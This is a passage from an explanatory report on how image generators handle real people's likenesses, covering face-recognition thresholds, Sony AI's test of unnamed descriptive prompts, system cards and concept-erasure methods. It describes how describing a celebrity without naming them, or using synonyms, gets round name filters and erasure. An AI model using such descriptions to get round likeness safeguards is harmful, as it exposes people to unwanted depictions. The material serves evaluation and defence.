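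Some relatives match even at a very strict threshold. NIST slides show two commercial recognisers matching a pair of twins, and Ngan with her sister, at thresholds where fewer than 5 in 10 million pairs of strangers would match. Twins and other multiples make up about 3% of births in the United States. An actor's sister who asks for a portrait of herself could trigger the check. Raising the threshold enough to prevent that might let through some pictures of the actor.

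According to Biometric Update, NIST hopes that if developers concentrate on telling twins apart, the morphing problem "may naturally go away". That would help border agencies but might weaken output checks, because a recogniser that can tell twins apart could presumably also tell an actor from a blend that is only half the actor.

The choice of threshold should depend partly on the consequences of an error. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency with little morph fraud and few investigators might choose a high threshold, while one that can send doubtful applicants to an office to be photographed might choose a low one. If a user wants an invented face and the first one triggers a match, a generator can easily draw another, and the user may never notice. But when users upload their own photographs, a different face is no use to them, and a false match stops them from making pictures of themselves.

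### Resemblance by chance

Studies of synthetic face collections show how often invented faces match real people. Developers make these collections to train recognition software without photographs of real people. Researchers have checked them for "identity leakage", where the generator reproduces faces from its training data.

*Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared six collections of synthetic faces with the photographs used to train their generators. Nearly every synthetic face had a match among the photographs, even at a threshold where only one pair of strangers in 10,000 would match. But when the researchers looked at the closest pairs, some plainly didn't show the same person, and others showed children, who are hard for both software and people to tell apart. The researchers then kept only the pairs that several observers all agreed were matches. All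 six collections still contained convincing copies of real people.

One of these collections, DCFace, had already been through something like an output check. Its developers had used a fixed threshold to remove generated faces that were too similar to the training photographs. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel still found leaked faces in it, a small but direct example of a similarity check missing likenesses people could see.

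Borsukiewicz and colleagues then tested how much of the apparent leakage was due to chance. They compared nine synthetic collections with four real ones, some of which the generators had never used. At a threshold that wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of strangers, all or nearly all the synthetic faces matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,572 people, whether or not the generator had trained on it. A generator can't have copied people it has never processed, so these matches, which the researchers call "phantom leakage", must be mostly coincidence, as expected from the multiplication above. For one synthetic collection, real people resembled their closest lookalikes in CASIA-WebFace even more than they resembled the synthetic faces.

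Whether software matches a mixed face to a real person could depend on the recogniser. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared HyperFace, a collection of synthetic faces, with CelebA, a set of photographs of 10,177 people. One recogniser matched 0.3% of the synthetic faces and another matched 97.4%, although the researchers had set both to the same false match rate on the same test photographs. So a company that sets a threshold using one sample of faces can't assume that the error rate will be the same for its generator's pictures. It would have to measure false matches on those pictures.

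The ten real photographs closest to each synthetic face most often showed six to eight different people. In most collections, a single person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of the synthetic faces. An invented face tends to have several distant lookalikes and no obvious original, which fits the composite argument's idea of a face that depicts nobody in particular. A face-recognition check may therefore give an invented face the same pattern of moderate scores as a deliberate blend of several celebrities.

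Chance doesn't explain every match, though. Borsukiewicz and colleagues devised a score that compares how closely synthetic faces resemble real people with how closely real people resemble one another. A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than other real people are. Most comparisons scored below 50, but the collection CemiFace scored 93.3 against photographs of people who had helped to define its identities. Five of its 55 pictures of each synthetic person were copies of real photographs, but the score remained high without them. The method can show that a generator leaks identities in general, but it can't show whether a particular picture is a likeness, which an output check has to determine.

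### Looking only for people who enrol

YouTube avoids part of the threshold problem by limiting whose faces are in the reference set and having people decide what to do about a match. *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* describes a tool that searches AI-generated videos for the faces of participants who have verified their identity. YouTube first offered it to creators who earn money on the platform, then to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. When the tool finds a match, the participant can review the video and ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube may refuse if the video is parody, satire or otherwise in the public interest.

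A false match in this system takes up some of the participant's time, but the video stays online. YouTube can therefore set a lower threshold for a match than would be practical if the system blocked pictures automatically, and participants are well placed to recognise themselves in a partial likeness. But they may also object to lookalikes, which is one reason for YouTube to make the final decision itself. The announcement gives no error rates and doesn't mention blends, so it is unclear how much of a blended face would have to come from a participant for the tool to detect it.

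An image generator couldn't easily copy the review step. It has to return a picture within seconds or minutes, and sending a user's private picture to an actor for approval would raise privacy problems, especially if the face turned out to be the user's own. It could copy the enrolment step, which would keep the reference set small and false matches manageable. But the comparison wouldn't protect people who hadn't enrolled, and a blend of an enrolled actor with an unenrolled one would be checked against only the enrolled actor.

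## What commercial image generators do when the name is left out

Sony AI ran the largest published test of how often commercial products return a recognisable person when the user describes someone without naming them. Experiments with morphs and recognition software don't measure this. For *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts to each of fourteen image generators in March and published the results in July. Sony has a stake in the results because it owns many characters of the kind that generators imitate, but the paper is open about its method and weaknesses.

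### How Sony AI ran the test

The prompts covered 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, 38 comic-book superheroes and villains, 43 other cartoon and manga characters, 35 video-game characters and 39 company logos. The celebrities included Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the Korean actor Park Bo-gum.

Each subject had nine prompts. Three contained the name, either alone or followed by a description of the subject's appearance. The other six left the name out and gave a description of about 30 words, one of about 60 words, or a list of up to 50 keywords, with two versions of each. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, wrote the descriptions and keywords, and software discarded any that contained the name or a known alias.

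Three of the generators were open models that the researchers ran on their own computers, and these refused nothing. The other eleven were hosted services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI, so their results reflect whatever filters the companies ran alongside the models.

Each request could end in a refusal, a picture with recognisable content, or a picture without it. Hoag and colleagues calculated each system's refusal rate and its occurrence rate, which is the share of all requests, including refused ones, that produced recognisable content. A system can therefore lower its occurrence rate by refusing more requests.

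Dividing the occurrence rate by (1 − refusal rate) gives the share of returned pictures that were recognisable. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 50% of all requests and had an occurrence rate of 17%, so about 34% of its accepted requests produced recognisable content. Flux.1-dev, an open model that refused nothing, had the same rate. Titan's low occurrence rate therefore seems to result more from its refusals than from any inability to draw famous subjects.

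The researchers identified refusals from the services' error codes. A code for filtered content doesn't show which layer stopped the request, or even that likeness was the reason, though the prompts contained little else to object to. Google's Nano Banana had no such code, so the researchers inferred its refusals from "unknown" errors, which it returned for prompts that other services had filtered.

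The researchers counted a picture as recognisable if Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in both pictures and text, detected any known character, real person or logo in it. The model received the picture without the prompt or the subject's name, so a request for one actor would count as an occurrence even if the picture showed a different actor, or a famous logo on someone's jacket.

### Requests with and without a name

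Across the fourteen generators, named requests produced recognisable content about 50% of the time on average, and unnamed requests 27% to 28%. The strictest systems were Titan, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image. Each refused about 80% of named requests, two to five times its rate for unnamed ones. The named requests they accepted were mostly for logos; they refused nearly 100% in the other categories, including celebrities. Stability AI's three hosted models refused only about 1% of all requests.

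None of the prompts asked for a mixture of two people, so the test provides no direct evidence about blends. However, adding a long description after a name did not lower the refusal rate, which suggests that the stricter systems can pick a name out of the text around it. They would probably also refuse to mix two celebrities if they recognised either name.

It is unclear whether Qwen3-VL would have counted such a blend if a generator had drawn one. Its instructions were to count partial and altered depictions, but to answer "no" if a picture was too generic for a single name. An even blend could fall under either instruction.

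On average, systems refused 7% to 8% of requests that left out the name, which a list of celebrities' names can't explain. Hoag and colleagues suggest that the strictest companies combine name lists with classifiers that check the finished picture. They had expected lists to protect famous people more, but systems refused requests for better-known subjects only about 1.2 times as often as requests for less-known ones. This small difference is weak evidence against the importance of lists, because Llama, a small language model, suggested the less-known subjects, and anyone it can suggest is probably still fairly famous.

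Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 rarely refused to depict celebrities, although Google documents a celebrity filter for its image generators. Superheroes were the only category in which either model refused more than 5% of requests, so each model refused at most about 20 of the 414 requests for celebrities. Of those 414 requests, 138 included a name. Even if all the refusals were of named requests, each model refused at most about one in seven of them. The models may have refused so few because Google's filter covers photorealistic pictures and the basic named prompts didn't ask for a photograph.

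Smaller tests of named public figures also show large differences between companies. According to NewsGuard, Google's Nano Banana Pro produced the requested people in all nine prompts that involved public figures, while Midjourney blocked every request for Joe Biden or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest and found "a patchwork of restrictions". So leaving out the name avoids a strict rule in some products, but others restrict named requests very little.

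### Celebrities without their names

The average of 27% to 28% for unnamed requests overstates how often the generators produce recognisable images of real people, because logos and fictional characters account for most of it. When a prompt described a celebrity without the name, the generators gave a recognisable result 7% to 8% of the time on average, depending on the kind of description. They refused 4% to 6% of these requests. For superheroes, the 60-word descriptions and keyword lists gave a recognisable result 47% to 48% of the time.

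The table shows each generator's results for all requests and for unnamed celebrities. The celebrity columns average the three kinds of description, which had 276 prompts in total, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

| Generator | All requests: refused | All requests: recognisable | Unnamed celebrities: refused | Unnamed celebrities: recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% | 0% | 2% |
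| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% | 0% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% | 1% | 12% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% | 1% | 6% |
| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% | 1% | 6% |
| Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% | Under 1% | 17% |
| Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% | 2% | 9% |
| Nano Banana | 11% | 45% | 26% | 12% |
| DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 5% | 14% |
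| Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 1% | 3% |
| Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 27% | 4% |
| Average | 12% | 34% | 5% | 7% |

Imagen 4 returned a recognisable picture most often, for about one in six requests that described a celebrity without naming them. Flux.1-dev, PixArt-Sigma and DALL·E 3 did so for about one in fifty. In the three strictest systems, leaving out the name raised the chance of a recognisable picture from almost nothing to 3% or 4%. The pattern argument predicts this increase, since a description gets past a restriction that stops the name. But the increase is small, and some of those pictures may have shown someone other than the celebrity described.

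A recognisable picture also doesn't always mean that a restriction failed. OpenAI has allowed pictures of adult public figures since March 2025, so most of the pictures behind GPT Image 1's 14% occurrence rate presumably broke none of the company's rules. The rate counts recognisable pictures whether or not the company tried to prevent them.

Hoag and colleagues illustrate the contrast with examples in which fourteen generators each received four prompts, two with the name and two without. For Wonder Woman, the generators refused 15 of the 56 requests, and the detector recognised 40 of the 41 resulting pictures. For the actor Daniel Craig, they refused only 7, but the detector recognised just 19 of the 49 pictures. At least 21 of those 49 pictures came from prompts that named Craig, so the detector recognised nobody in at least two pictures made with his name.

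### Why the descriptions produced so few celebrities

The descriptions may have been too generic. Those of Craig covered hair, eyes, jaw and build in terms that would fit thousands of men. The short description of Wonder Woman got her hair colour wrong, but it included her tiara, lasso and costume, which hardly anyone else wears. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?*, also found that image and video generators could produce close likenesses of protected fictional characters from descriptive details alone.

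The 30-word and 60-word descriptions of celebrities both gave a recognisable result about 8% of the time, which suggests that vagueness was not the only problem. However, the extra words may have added little that was specific to the person, since faces are hard to describe precisely. Llama is also a small model, and a better writer might have done better.

Differences in training must matter too. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Flux.1-dev had no filters and received the same descriptions, but one gave a recognisable result for 11% of the descriptions and the other for 2%. Alper and colleagues also found that Flux models drew some celebrities poorly even when given their names. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training images or made the models unlearn their faces, but they have no direct evidence of either.

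Output checks could also have blocked likenesses before the researchers could count them. A blocked picture counts as a refusal, so adding the refusal rate to the rate of recognisable results gives an upper limit on how often a generator drew a likeness, blocked or not. For unnamed celebrity requests, that limit is under 4% for Gen-4 Image and averages about 13% across all fourteen generators. These limits don't apply if a service silently alters the face instead of refusing, which the researchers consider possible.

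Titan and Nano Banana refused far more of these requests than the other systems. Titan refused 39% of the 60-word descriptions of celebrities and gave a recognisable result for 5%. Many of Titan's refusals probably blocked pictures that would not have shown anyone recognisable. If every refusal had prevented a likeness, Titan would have produced one for 44% of the descriptions without its refusals, compared with 3%, 4% and 12% for the three open models.

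Nano Banana refused 39% of the shorter descriptions and 34% of the longer ones, but only 4% of the keyword lists. The keyword lists gave a recognisable result 16% of the time, compared with 12% for the shorter descriptions and 8% for the longer ones. If a check on finished faces had caused the refusals, it should have stopped more of the keyword pictures. The wording of the descriptions probably triggered most of the refusals, although some of the "unknown" errors might have had another cause.

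Finally, the detector may have been wrong. Its accuracy was 67.7%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was only 0.71. A detector that flagged every picture in the same test set would have scored 0.63. Together, the accuracy and F1 score imply that the detector flagged about 86% of the pictures that showed the intended subject and about 48% of those that didn't. Some of the latter may have been correct detections of a different character.

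That error rate evidently doesn't apply to ordinary faces, which would have made a result of 7% meaningless. The detector found a likeness in only about 1% of the pictures that Flux.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma made from short descriptions of celebrities, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1% of these models' generic faces. Missed likenesses are a bigger worry, because Qwen3-VL can recognise only people it has learned about, and nobody labelled these pictures by hand to count the misses. It probably missed more of the less famous celebrities.

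Generic descriptions seem to be the main reason for the low average, and differences in training probably explain much of the spread between models. The result counts against the strongest form of the pattern argument, because an ordinary physical description didn't produce the right face for most celebrities. It doesn't set an upper limit on what a determined user could achieve. The average may also combine a few very distinctive people whose faces appear often with many others whose faces never appear.

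### When the system removes the name itself

A company can also remove the name from a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the first version of its video generator, describes a language model that rewrites users' prompts. Among other changes, the model removes public figures' names and "grounds" people by giving them specific attributes. The generator then receives a description much like those in Sony AI's unnamed prompts.

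Those prompts therefore also give a rough idea of how well such rewriting protects people. Generic descriptions of celebrities seldom produce a recognisable face, so replacing the name with one should usually be enough. For superheroes, this would work badly unless the rewriter also changed the costume. If the rewriter kept too close to the user's request, it might describe a very distinctive person well enough for the image to still resemble them.

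DALL·E 3's results are consistent with this. Hoag and colleagues note that OpenAI specifically mentions intellectual property for only one of the safeguards it lists for DALL·E 3, prompt transformations. DALL·E 3 refused 11% of all requests and gave recognisable content for 18%. Gen-4 Image gave recognisable content at almost the same rate, 19%, but refused nearly three times as many requests. Prompt rewriting could explain how DALL·E 3 avoided so many likenesses with so few refusals, though nobody has tested the model with rewriting turned off.

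OpenAI says it trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn harmful requests into safe ones. If a user asks for a blend of two actors and gets an invented face, the system may have failed to blend them or changed the request to avoid doing so, and a refusal rate would not count either case.

### What companies' own tests measure

OpenAI and Google publish system cards or model cards for their generators, but these contain little about likeness. The first Sora card describes a filter for misuse of likeness and reports that outside testers made more than 15,000 generations, including some from pictures of public figures. It gives scores for sexual content and deceptive election content, but does not report how often the system depicted a real person without permission.

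According to the Sora 2 card, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 98.40% of unsafe results and let through 97.60% of harmless ones on adversarial prompts for sexual content that used someone's likeness. For sexual content without a likeness, the figures were 96.04% and 96.20%. These are good scores for a serious harm, but they don't show how well the safeguards would detect an ordinary, fully clothed video of an actor who hadn't consented, such as those users made of Bryan Cranston soon after Sora 2's release. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI planned to end developers' access to Sora on September 24, 2026, about five months after closing the app.

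For still images, the closest figures are for the mixed category in the ChatGPT Images 2.5 card. In the main version, unsafe images would have reached the user for 1.64% of prompts. The safeguards blocked unsafe results for another 23.9%, so they stopped about 94% of the unsafe images in this category. The rate of unsafe images that would have reached the user was 1.53% for the model's other version and 2.08% for Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference from Images 2.0.

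Even if OpenAI reported a separate figure for real people, that figure would measure something different from Sony AI's occurrence rate. OpenAI's test counts pictures that break its policies, and a harmless portrait of a film star generally doesn't, so a model could reliably draw celebrities from descriptions and still score well.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a video model released in May, gives no figures for likeness. It mentions production filters, automated attacks and tests by specialists outside the development team. It also says the model can change what people say in an existing video, but Google is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it safely. Withholding the whole feature protects people whether or not the user names them, but it prevents users from editing speech in videos of themselves.

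The companies may have changed their safeguards since Sony AI's test, and several of the models it covered already have successors, but newer models don't necessarily have stricter safeguards. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated an earlier test of fake election images on six generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Their test concerned election disinformation, so it is weak evidence about prompts that describe a person without naming them. Users have publicly reported getting past likeness restrictions, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* describes OpenAI's response to unwanted celebrity videos.

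### Blocking people who don't exist

Some services check the faces in reference images that users supply, whatever the prompt says. The video models Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 do this, according to *Content Policy & Copyright*, a help page from Scenario, a company that offers many generators. If the check finds a well-known face, the job fails with a message about "likeness to public figure(s)". Scenario advises customers to use an AI-generated portrait instead of a real photograph.

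But a generated portrait can look like a celebrity by accident. In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes making story characters with Google's tools. When asked whether the characters resembled anyone famous, Gemini often named Jennifer Lawrence. In one case, the user asked the system to add a face to a photograph of a friend seen from behind. The result looked like Lawrence, and the system then refused for a while to work on it.

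This is weak evidence about the cause. The error messages were vague, and Gemini suggested Lawrence even for a character with dark skin, so it may have named celebrities mainly because the user asked it to. A reply on the forum blamed filters meant to prevent deepfakes, and said that generic requests for attractive people often produce faces that resemble famous actors. If that is right, a short description can produce the likeness of a celebrity the user never had in mind, and Sony AI's detector would have counted it as an occurrence.

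The user argued that a system shouldn't generate a face and then refuse to edit it. Replacing the face would solve the problem only if the check detected the resemblance in the first picture. This user made reference sheets showing each character from several sides, then used them to place the same character in new scenes. When a later request failed, the character's face was already established, and changing it would have made them a different character.

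## Removing a person from the model itself

Concept erasure changes the model itself and is meant to make it draw somebody else when asked for the erased person. A filter or an output check, by contrast, has to catch the likeness every time someone asks for it. Researchers test erasure on open models, mostly an old version of Stable Diffusion, and measure how often the erased person is still recognisable and how well the model still draws everyone else.

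### Training the model to draw a stranger

In ordinary training, a diffusion model receives a picture with noise added and learns to predict the noise. The noisy picture is

zₜ = αₜz + σₜε

Here z is a compressed version of the original picture, ε is random noise, and αₜ and σₜ set how much of each is present at step t. Subtracting the right noise gives back the original picture.

To erase a person, a developer changes which prediction counts as right. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, write out one version of this training target, which they used to erase Taylor Swift:

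1. They took 50 pictures of Swift and made a counterpart of each, using an image editor to replace Swift's face with an invented one and keep the pose, clothing and scene.
2. They added noise to the pictures of Swift.
3. They trained the model to predict the noise that would lead to the counterpart instead of the original.
4. They also trained it to keep its old predictions for the counterparts, so that it would not forget how to draw other things.

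The target for the third step is

ε* = (zₜ − αₜz_new)/σₜ = ε + (αₜ/σₜ)(z_Swift − z_new)

The second form comes from substituting the formula for zₜ. It shows that the model learns to treat the difference between Swift and the stranger as more noise to remove. The full training loss has three parts:

loss = ½‖prediction with the caption − ε*‖² + ½‖prediction without a caption − ε*‖² + ‖new prediction − old prediction‖²

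The first two parts use the noisy pictures of Swift, and the third uses the noisy counterparts. Many earlier methods only change how the model responds to prompts about the person, but a model can learn a new response to a name and still be able to draw the face. Xiang and colleagues added the part without a caption for this reason, which is much the same as the pattern argument about filters.

With ordinary prompts, recognition software identified Swift in every test picture from the original model and in none from the retrained one. It still identified Swift in 38% of pictures after erasure with the 2023 method by Gandikota and colleagues.

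### Changing what a name means to the model

A developer can also edit the text encoder instead of the image network, as Farashah and colleagues do in TEA. For each celebrity, a language model writes ten prompts that would produce the person and, for each prompt, five similar ones that leave the person out. A small network called a discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart by their embeddings, while the encoder learns to make the embeddings indistinguishable. A penalty keeps the embeddings of the prompts without the person close to their original values. If training succeeds, the image network receives much the same input for the celebrity's name as for an unnamed person.

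Farashah and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining risk:

risk with target prompts ≤ risk with other prompts + D

The probability that a target prompt produces the person is at most the probability for other prompts plus D, which measures how well the best classifier can still tell the two kinds of prompt apart. D is the share of target prompts that the classifier flags minus the share of other prompts that it flags. Suppose the other prompts produce the person 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of the target prompts and 25% of the others. D is then 5 percentage points, so the target prompts can produce the person at most 6% of the time. The proof covers only the kinds of prompt that the developer counted as targets, so a description unlike any of them might still produce the person's face.

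Other methods suppress selected features inside the model. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off has side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, where each feature ideally has one meaning. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) attach one to the text encoder in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*. To erase Bill Clinton, they find the features that respond most strongly to either part of his name, exclude those that also respond to people or things they want to keep, and turn down the rest.

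They apply this edit only if a test of the embeddings suggests that the prompt contains an erased concept. The test protects depictions of everyone else very well, but it also makes the method partly a prompt classifier. If the test doesn't connect a description with Clinton, the model draws what it would have drawn without the edit.

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder inside video models, at a layer where the picture is taking shape. It keeps a feature for one celebrity only if the feature responds more strongly to that person than to the background or any other celebrity in the set. During generation, these features locate the person in each frame, and the system steers only that area towards something else. Because the features respond to the forming picture as well as to the words, they might detect someone whom the prompt describes but doesn't name,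 though this would need its own test.

### How the standard benchmark keeps score

The usual celebrity test comes from the paper on MACE, an earlier erasure method, and uses five prompt templates that contain a person's name. In Farashah and colleagues' version, the edited model makes 250 pictures of the erased people and 2,500 of 100 other celebrities. A program called the GIPHY Celebrity Detector then picks the most likely match for the person in each picture.

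If e is the share of pictures of erased people that the detector names correctly, and r is the same share for the other celebrities, the overall score is their harmonic mean after reversing e:

H = 2(1 − e)r / ((1 − e) + r)

This score is low if the model can still draw the people it was meant to forget or can no longer draw the people it was meant to keep. An ordinary model that draws 90% of both groups recognisably scores 18%, and a model that draws nobody recognisably scores 0%.

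The share e can still mislead on its own, because the detector counts a picture without a face as a successful erasure. With Gandikota and colleagues' method, only 66% to 74% of the pictures of erased people contained a detectable face. With TEA, at least 96.8% did, so it mostly replaced the person instead of spoiling the picture.

The detector also produces false positives. Xiang and colleagues looked at eight pictures that it had labelled as Taylor Swift after erasure and found nothing recognisable of Swift in any of them. A more basic limitation is that the prompts contain names, so a good score shows only that using the name no longer works. It does not show that the person has been removed from the model.

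The 100 other celebrities stay the same whichever person the developer erases, so they aren't chosen for resembling that person. An average over all 100 could hide serious damage to the model's depictions of one or two lookalikes.

### Too narrow or too broad

Models seem to represent people largely through shared features, so a narrow edit may leave other ways to generate the person's face, and a broad one may change how the model depicts people who look similar.

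Tian and colleagues tested earlier methods by erasing 50 celebrities at once and checking whether the model could still draw 100 other celebrities. Before the erasure, about 89% of its pictures of the 100 others were recognisable. Concept Ablation kept that figure at 87%, but 90% of the pictures of erased people were still recognisable. AdvUnlearn reduced recognition of the erased people to zero, but also cut the figure for the others to 3%.

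Their own method scored 0% for the erased people and 89% for the others. However, they had trained the autoencoder on a list of 200 celebrities' names, so the result is weaker evidence about people outside that list. The output for ordinary users' prompts that it had not trained on was almost unchanged.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of this kind of damage. Its benchmark, EraseBench, tests objects and artists' styles, not people's faces. The researchers erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion, such as "cat". They then prompted the model for that concept, for synonyms or close relatives of it ("kitten", "tabby"), and for similar things the model should still be able to draw (tigers, cheetahs). They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to check whether each picture showed what the prompt asked for.

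| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Erased artist | Related terms | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| ESD (Gandikota and colleagues' method) | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |
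| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |

With every method, synonyms brought the erased concept back more often than its own name did. This result comes closest, of those here, to testing descriptions that don't use names. It supports the pattern argument, though "kitten" is a much easier substitute for "cat" than a list of facial features is for an actor's name.

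Erasure also damaged similar concepts. UCE damaged similar objects the least, but it also left the erased object recognisable most often. The damage was greater for artists than for objects. Erasing Degas, for example, changed the model's imitations of Mary Cassatt. Artists are probably a better guide than objects to how erasure would affect faces, since each artist is a named individual whose style overlaps with other people's.

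One remedy is to give the erasure method a list of similar things to protect, but this can weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and protected tigers, panthers and other relatives, the model drew those animals better, though still with distortions. The cat itself also reappeared more as they protected more relatives. If faces behave the same way, protecting an actor's lookalikes would make the actor harder to erase.

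Dog breeds show the same conflict between erasing some concepts and preserving similar ones. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased ten breeds at once. MACE left under 1% of the pictures of those breeds recognisable, but only 1.5% of the pictures of the remaining breeds. Their own method, NLCE, kept 92% of the remaining breeds recognisable, but 27% of the pictures of the erased breeds also stayed recognisable.

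### Results for celebrities

The 2026 methods handle celebrities much better than this, at least in small numbers. Farashah and colleagues used TEA to erase one, five or ten people, and in each case the detector recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of pictures. It recognised other celebrities in 89.8% of their pictures before erasure. That share barely changed after one person was erased, but fell to 82.6% after ten. An opt-out list could easily contain thousands of names, and the loss could then be larger.

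A rival method, GLoCE, adds a small module for each erased person and applies it only where it detects that person. It did less damage to pictures of the other celebrities, but left 5.2% of the pictures of erased people recognisable when five or ten people were erased.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) presents CARE, a method that directly addresses the features an erased person shares with other people. CARE edits the vectors through which the words of a prompt affect the picture. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the part of each vector that points in the erased person's direction, but that direction also contains features that faces have in common.

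Suppose three numbers describe a face. The first measures what all faces share, the second what is distinctive about actor A, and the third what is distinctive about actor B. A is (3, 1, 0) and B is (3, 0, 1). Subtracting everything in A's direction turns A into (0, 0, 0), which no longer represents a face. It also turns B into (0.3, −0.9, 1), which has lost 90% of the shared part.

CARE first adjusts the direction, using a few examples of people to keep:

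d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

Here t is the erased person's vector, the rows of the matrix B are the vectors of the M people to keep, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how strongly the method protects what those people have in common. If the people to keep are all (3, 0, 0) and γ is 0.1, d is about (0.33, 10, 0), which is almost entirely in the direction that distinguishes A. Subtracting each vector's component along d turns A into (2.96, −0.10, 0), a generic face, and B into (3.00, −0.10, 1), which is almost unchanged.

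Upman and colleagues used CARE to erase Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump in turn, and compared it with other erasure methods, including AdaVD and MACE. They measured erasure with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture fits its prompt, and damage to other pictures with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of pictures are more alike. Erasing Lee lowered his CLIP score from 30.8 to 18.4 with CARE and to 20.7 with AdaVD. The FID for Tom Cruise after Lee was erased was 5.9 with CARE, 13.1 with AdaVD and 71.2 with MACE. Across the three erasures, CARE did less damage than AdaVD in 11 of 12 comparisons.

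The exception was Anne Hathaway, whose pictures changed slightly more when CARE erased Melania Trump than when AdaVD did. Upman and colleagues think Melania Trump's representation is more entangled with those of the people the model should still be able to depict.

They also found a version of the problem with protected lists. When they filled the set of people to keep with people related to Lee, the CLIP score for Lee rose from 17.2 to 22.9, meaning the erasure was weaker. When they set γ very low, the erasure hardly worked. CLIP scores measure how well a picture matches a text, not how many viewers would still recognise Lee.

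Monroe is a useful case because Fraser reported generating her face from descriptions alone. Trying such descriptions on a model after erasure would directly test the removal argument, but the CARE results do not include this test.

Wang and colleagues erased Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift, one at a time, from two video models. A detector still recognised the erased person in 8% of cases on CogVideoX and 19.2% on HunyuanVideo. It recognised the other four in 58.6% and 61.5% of cases, close to or better than the results of earlier methods. One earlier method, VideoEraser, reduced recognition of Trump further, to 3%, but also reduced recognition of the others to 52.1%.

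Wang and colleagues also measured how exclusive the chosen features were. On average, 76% of a feature's activity across the five people came from videos of the person it was meant to represent, compared with 37% for a simpler autoencoder and the 20% expected from a feature that responded equally to all five. The rest came from videos of the other four people, and this overlap would probably be greater in a larger group with more lookalikes.

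### Two people in one picture

The nearest published test to a blend uses prompts that name two celebrities, one erased and one not. Shi and colleagues used it for NLCE, with Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton as the erased people. NLCE works in three stages:

1. It weakens the directions associated with the erased person and restores some of what similar concepts need.
2. It finds the parts of the picture that still respond to the erased person's name.
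3. It sets the model's internal features in those parts to zero.

| Method | Kendrick recognised | Other person | Musk recognised | Other person | Clinton recognised | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLCE | 0% | 94% | 0% | 93% | 1% | 97% |
| GLoCE | 1% | 95% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| MACE | 10% | 78% | 0% | 71% | 8% | 65% |
| SPM | 0% | 43% | 58% | 73% | 5% | 58% |
| ESD-u (a variant of ESD) | 1% | 23% | 1% | 39% | 0% | 15% |

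The best methods could therefore remove one named person and leave the other recognisable, even when the prompt included both names. This is encouraging for a user who wants a group picture and for the person who remains in it.

But NLCE can clear one face in a picture of two people and leave the other alone because the faces are in different places. In a blend, both people contribute to the same eyes and mouth. Clearing every area that responds to the erased name might destroy the whole face, while clearing less might leave a partial likeness. The scoring wouldn't work well for blends either, because the detector outputs only the most likely name. If that were the other actor's name, the erasure would count as a complete success, even if fans could still see a resemblance to the erased actor.

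The arithmetic for CARE gives a rough idea of what might happen instead. An even blend of A and B is (3, 0.5, 0.5). If A is the erased person, subtracting along d leaves about (2.98, −0.10, 0.5), a generic face with B's distinctive features at half strength. TEA should have a similar effect because it moves A's name towards an unnamed stranger, so mixing A with B would dilute B's features with a stranger's.

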